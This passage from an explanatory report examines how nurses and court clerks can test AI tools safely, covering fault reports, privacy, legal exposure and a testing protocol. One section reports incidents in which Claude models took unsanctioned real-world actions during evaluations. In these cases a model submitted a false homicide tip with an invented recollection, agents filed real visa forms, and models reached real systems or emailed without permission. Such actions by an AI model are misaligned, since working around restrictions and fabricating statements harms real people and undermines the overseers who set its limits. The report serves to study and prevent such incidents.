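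A fair comparison of specialists and non-specialists would count confirmed faults and note which ones both groups found. Suppose nurses find 12 faults in a documentation tool, engineers find 15, and 3 are the same. The engineers found more, but the hospital would have missed 9 faults without the nurses. The hospital would also want to know how serious those 9 were and what the nurses' time cost.

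### Writing a report that someone can act on

McGregor and colleagues treat a good report of an AI fault as a scientific argument that the system regularly fails to work as documented. A clerk's complaint that "the summariser is unreliable" is too vague for a technician to act on. A single bad summary is more useful, but it doesn't show whether the tool fails one time in three or one time in a thousand.

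Suppose the clerk suspects that the tool drops the last pages of long files. She tries it on 20 long files and 20 short ones, and it drops the last pages of 9 long files and none of the short ones. Her report should include:

- what the tool is supposed to do, and where the vendor or employer says so
- the date, the version of the tool and its settings
- the files she used and exactly what she asked for
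- all 40 summaries, including the good ones
- what could happen if someone relied on a bad summary

Leaving out the good summaries would make the fault look more common than it is. At the OLMo event, software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. In spot checks, the panel still found that some participants had made claims their own data contradicted.

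Finding all 20 long files intact would have been only weak evidence that the tool was safe, as with the lawyer who checks 20 summaries.

Someone then has to judge each report. The OLMo panel fully reviewed only the reports that passed quick checks. It also talked to participants about what was missing, which helped several of them turn weak reports into good ones. McGregor and colleagues warn that reports on legal or medical faults may need judges with legal or medical expertise. They suggest that an organisation consider prohibiting any use of its model for which it can't judge reports. A hospital could apply a similar rule and introduce a wound-care tool only if someone who understands wound care will read the nurses' reports.

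The process often fails at the correction stage. Will called red teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for acting on the results. David, an auditor hired by a developer to test a model, was told that his team's prompts might be used to update the model's safety filters, but he never found out whether anything had changed. Without that information, testers can't check the correction or learn which of their reports were useful.

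Even a willing developer may not be able to remove a fault completely. Zhì said that AI has no equivalent of the software update that fixes a security hole for good. Gavin, another practitioner, said that the solution is often to change the system around the model. This gives employers more power to deal with faults than they may realise. While it waits for the vendor, the clerk's office could split long files before summarising them, or stop using the tool for them. Someone should then repeat the clerk's 40 tests, and try some new files, to see whether the change worked.

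### Whether testing a tool improves the tester's judgement

Chang and colleagues think the clinicians learned from their exercise, and that a participant might now check the doses in an AI summary more carefully, use a different tool for calculations, and leave out a patient's race where it isn't relevant. These changes would bring clinicians closer to calibrated reliance, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone's behaviour changed.

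The studies of the OLMo event and the university contest didn't either. Some participants at the OLMo event learned to produce better evidence. One security engineer began with single tricks, which the panel rejected, and ended with systematic demonstrations that helped earn him $2,350. That skill is valuable for reporting faults, but it doesn't show that he became better at noticing a wrong answer when he wasn't looking for one. Singh and colleagues also interviewed Emma, an academic whom several companies had hired as a tester, and she felt that she learned more from each model. She may well be right, but students who used a chatbot to make diagnoses could not tell whether it had helped or harmed them.

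Practising on failures helped people in the spacecraft experiments by Bahner and colleagues, but only with the kind of failure they had practised on. A nurse who spends an afternoon finding invented doses might get no better at noticing a missing allergy. Because testers design their prompts to produce bad answers, testing could also make them too suspicious of the tool, as training with too many faulty notes could. Organisers could reduce this risk by having testers spend part of the session on routine requests, so they also see how often the tool gets things right.

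A hospital could test this with a fairly simple trial. It would randomly assign some nurses to red team a tool for two hours and others to use it normally for the same time. A few weeks later, both groups would judge the same AI-drafted notes, most of them sound, without knowing which were faulty. The faults should include some kinds that the testers had found and some that were new to them. The hospital could then compare the groups' sensitivity and response bias.

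## Risks created when staff test AI themselves

A hospital should work out what harm testing could cause before it asks nurses to spend two hours trying to make an AI tool fail. Nobody seems to have published a count of the harm frontline staff cause when they test AI. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from AI developers, outside researchers and people using the tools for ordinary work.

### Tests that reach real people

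The clearest examples are documented incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They happened during the company's own evaluations and internal use, not in tests by nurses or clerks.

In one test, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a page where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms.

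Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

In another case, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. This happened after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. The agents sent one application in May and 19 in August, and officials had not processed any when reviewers found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

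Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. The company calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

A test environment may also be less isolated than the testers think. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test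 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That test was a hacking exercise with internet access enabled and some safeguards disabled, so the figure does not show how often an office assistant would take such actions.

It takes far less for a test to cause harm on a ward or in a court office. Suppose a nurse tests whether an assistant will flag a tenfold overdose by entering the order for an invented patient, and the assistant sends it to the pharmacy without a warning. The pharmacist will probably catch it, but real patients wait while he does. If the nurse had used a real patient's record, the dose might have reached the patient. A clerk who tests how an agent handles a request to postpone a hearing could find that it has emailed both sides to say the hearing is off. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that an earlier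 model, Claude Opus 4.6, sent emails without permission in Anthropic's tests.

The best safeguard is to remove the tool's ability to act, because an instruction not to act may have gaps, like the one about forms, or the tool may not follow it. An IT worker should give the testers a copy that cannot reach the pharmacy or send outside mail, and confirm that both are blocked before testing starts. If the copy breaks, the testers should end the session, because a clerk with only one free afternoon could easily make the same mistake as the visa agents and use the real system.

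### Patient and client data

The easiest way to test an AI tool on realistic material is to paste in a real file. The documented disclosures happened during ordinary work, but a tester who pasted in a real file would cause the same harm.

In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a court report about a child at risk. The state's information commissioner found in 2024 that the worker had entered personal and sensitive details about the case, which disclosed them to OpenAI. In New South Wales, a former contractor for a flood-recovery housing programme uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT in March 2025. The state government said up to 3,000 people might be affected.

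The rules depend on where the data goes. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a specific kind of contract with any outside company that handles patient information for it. Such a contract may cover a nurse who tests an approved tool, but almost certainly not one who pastes a patient's note into a public chatbot. New York's ban on uploading court filings to public AI tools also applies to tests.

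Making a patient's record anonymous takes more than deleting the name. One of HIPAA's two methods requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including most dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. Few nurses could do this reliably in the ten minutes before testing an AI tool.

Invented data avoids the problem if testers start from the fault they want to look for, rather than from a real patient whose details they then change. But invented cases tend to be too tidy, so someone who knows the ward should add the late readings, odd abbreviations and contradictory entries found in real notes. If a fault appears only with real records, the hospital's privacy officer can decide whether someone may reproduce it inside the approved system. Screenshots also need care, because even a test with invented patients may capture a real patient's name at the edge of the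 screen.

### Terms of service, employers' rules and the law

A tester with good intentions can still break an AI company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited much of the work that outside testers do, such as trying to get past a model's safety filters. Companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but the terms also allowed them to suspend an honest researcher's account or take legal action.

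Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator produced what he called visual plagiarism. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars. These incidents are documented, though Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers. Their broader claim, that fear of punishment discourages testing, rests on informal discussions with colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing.

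They proposed that companies make two promises. Under a "legal safe harbour", a company would not sue people for good-faith research that followed its published rules for reporting flaws. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. Under a "technical safe harbour", the company would not suspend these researchers' accounts. To tell researchers from attackers, it could have universities or nonprofits vouch for people in advance, or let researchers appeal against a suspension.

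A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop a criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy is not a law, and asking a chatbot for biased or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

Developers have since offered part of this. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists a disclosure policy with a reporting form, payments for reporting some security flaws, and an email address for reporting safety problems. A clerk who finds a fault can therefore report it, but these reporting channels do not protect her account, and she may not qualify as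 an academic under OpenAI's safe harbour.

For most frontline workers, the employer's rules matter more than the developer's promises. The hospital or court usually buys its software from a company other than the model's developer. That vendor's contract may forbid testing, and the developer's promises bind neither the vendor nor the employer. Nurses fear retaliation for overriding a tool, and an employer could also discipline them for unauthorised testing.

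US and British computer-misuse laws depend heavily on whether a person had authority to access the data. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law just by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. A clerk who asks her office's AI assistant trick questions is therefore probably at little risk under that law. Her risk would be much greater if she got it to open a sealed file she has no right to see, even if she only wanted to show that it could. Written permission that names the tool, the dates and the kinds of test would remove most of the doubt, if the signer has the authority to grant access and has read the vendor's contract.

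### Distress

Testers sometimes have to ask for the worst output a system can produce. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Sachin Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that this work can harm red teamers' mental health in a particular way because they take part in the exchange. A content moderator looks at abuse someone else has written, whereas a red teamer may have to imagine what an abuser would ask for, type it, and then push for more.

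Pendse and colleagues treat harm to testers as a workplace safety issue. They look for protective practices in other jobs with similar demands, such as acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. Their argument is by analogy, so it does not show how many testers are harmed. The risk is probably negligible for staff who check an appointment assistant for wrong dates, but it could be serious for a nurse who spends an afternoon pretending to be a suicidal patient, especially if one of her own patients recently died by suicide.

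Frontline staff also know people like those in their test cases. A social worker who invents a case of child abuse will probably draw on cases she remembers, and she may have a visit to make the next morning.

Managers can reduce the risk by telling testers in advance what kind of material to expect and letting anyone decline without giving a reason. They can also keep sessions on disturbing subjects short, have people work in pairs, and leave time afterwards for testers to talk and return to ordinary work. Software can produce many of the variations on a cruel message, so testers don't have to write them all themselves. These precautions seem sensible, but nobody has established how well they work for nurses or clerks who test AI.

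### Too many poor reports

A tester can report an AI error in a minute, but the person who receives the report may need half an hour to check it. A similar imbalance affected curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. From 2019 the project paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after the project received a large number of poor reports, many written with AI. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

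If each report takes half an hour to assess, that fall triples the time needed to find one real flaw, from just over three hours to ten.

The project kept accepting reports without paying for them. By April, Stenberg said that good reports had largely replaced the junk but still took up hours of his day. AI tools had also improved by then, so the end of the payments may not explain the change. The episode does show that better reports don't solve the problem if nobody has time to read them.

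Curl is a documented case but an imperfect comparison. Its reports came from strangers who hoped to earn money, while a hospital's testers are a much smaller group of colleagues who can explain what they saw. The more likely problem in a hospital is that one busy person receives 40 versions of the same complaint after a training day and stops opening them.

Each tester could reproduce a fault once before reporting it, and one member of the group could merge duplicates and list the most harmful faults first. The number of testers should also depend on how many reports the recipient can read. Staff should skip these steps when a fault affects a real patient. A nurse who sees that an alert has failed on her ward, for example, should report it immediately.

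### Too few tests and too many failures

A tool that passes a handful of tests can look safer than it is, as with the lawyer's 20 summaries. If a tool fails at a rate p, and each test is independent, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Ward staff who have seen 20 perfect drafts still cannot rule out that the tool makes errors in about 14% of notes, or 28 of every 200.

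Even if staff ran hundreds of tests without finding an error, they would learn little about situations they hadn't tested. If they read every script aloud in a quiet office, for example, they would learn nothing about how the tool performs on a noisy ward. The results may also stop being true when the vendor updates the software.

This part of the argument is based on arithmetic, but the spacecraft experiment found a similar effect in people. Most students whose aid had never failed during practice missed its first failure. Nurses who watch a tool pass 20 tests might also become less alert, and they would have a test report to justify it.

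Striking failures can cause the opposite mistake among both testers and their colleagues, because people repeat the worst examples to each other. The drop in use after errors in the AI-made diagrams was measured, but those errors reflected how often the tool really failed, unlike the errors a red team finds.

Counting routine and hard cases separately helps with both problems. For example, testers might try a drafting tool on 40 routine conversations and 20 in which two people talk over each other.

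| Type of conversation | Faulty drafts in the test | Share of real visits | Faulty drafts per 1,000 real visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 95% | about 24 |
| People talking over each other | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5% | 20 |
| All | 9 of 60 (15%) | 100% | about 44 (4.4%) |

A colleague who hears only that 15% of the drafts were faulty will think the tool fails more than three times as often as it does, while one who hears only about the routine drafts will underestimate how often it fails. Staff can also act on the separate counts, because nearly half of the faulty notes come from one visit in twenty, and a social worker knows which visits those are. The estimate is rough, since staff found one failure among the routine drafts and could easily have found none or three.

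### A protocol for a ward or court office

Suppose a hospital ward wants to test an AI assistant that drafts handover notes and can place orders, and a court office wants to test an AI agent that sorts mail and answers routine questions. Each can spare three people for an afternoon.

| Step | Hospital ward | Court office |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The ward manager, IT department and privacy officer sign a one-page plan that names the tool, testers, date and kinds of test | The chief clerk and IT department sign a similar plan after checking the vendor's contract |
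| Test copy | Same version and settings as the live tool, with no link to patient records or the pharmacy | Same version and settings, with no link to the case system or the office's real mailboxes |
| Invented data | 60 made-up shifts, including late readings and the ward's own abbreviations | 60 made-up emails, including a rambling request to postpone tomorrow's hearing |
| Limits on actions | Orders go to a dummy list that only the testers can see | Replies go to a single test mailbox |
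| Record | All inputs and outputs, good and bad, stay on the hospital's system | The same, plus a list of everything the agent tried to send, move or delete |
| Named recipient | A senior nurse who works with IT and has set aside the next morning to read the results | A deputy clerk with the next morning free |
| Stopping rule | Stop if an order leaves the test copy, real patient data appears, the copy fails or a tester wants to stop | Stop if a message leaves the test mailbox, a real case appears, the copy fails or a tester wants to stop |

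Before the session, the IT worker tries to place a harmless order or send a harmless message from the copy, and confirms that it goes no further than the dummy list or test mailbox. Somebody should have watched for this in the Anthropic tests that were online by mistake. The testers write down what a correct output would contain before they run each case, so they can't talk themselves into accepting a merely plausible one afterwards. They count the routine cases, about 40 of the 60, separately from the hard ones.

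Software can enforce part of the stopping rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for the company's own evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A court office is unlikely to have such a monitor, but its IT department could block all outgoing mail from the test account and set up an alert for any attempt by the agent to send some.

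When a session stops early, one tester keeps the record while the IT worker disconnects the copy and checks the live systems for stray orders or messages. If an order or message has reached a pharmacist or litigant, someone phones that person the same day. The group doesn't start again until the IT worker knows what happened.

The person who receives the results also needs the authority to restrict the live tool. If the twelfth of 60 cases exposes a dangerous fault and a repeat confirms it, she should be able to act that afternoon, before the testers finish the rest.
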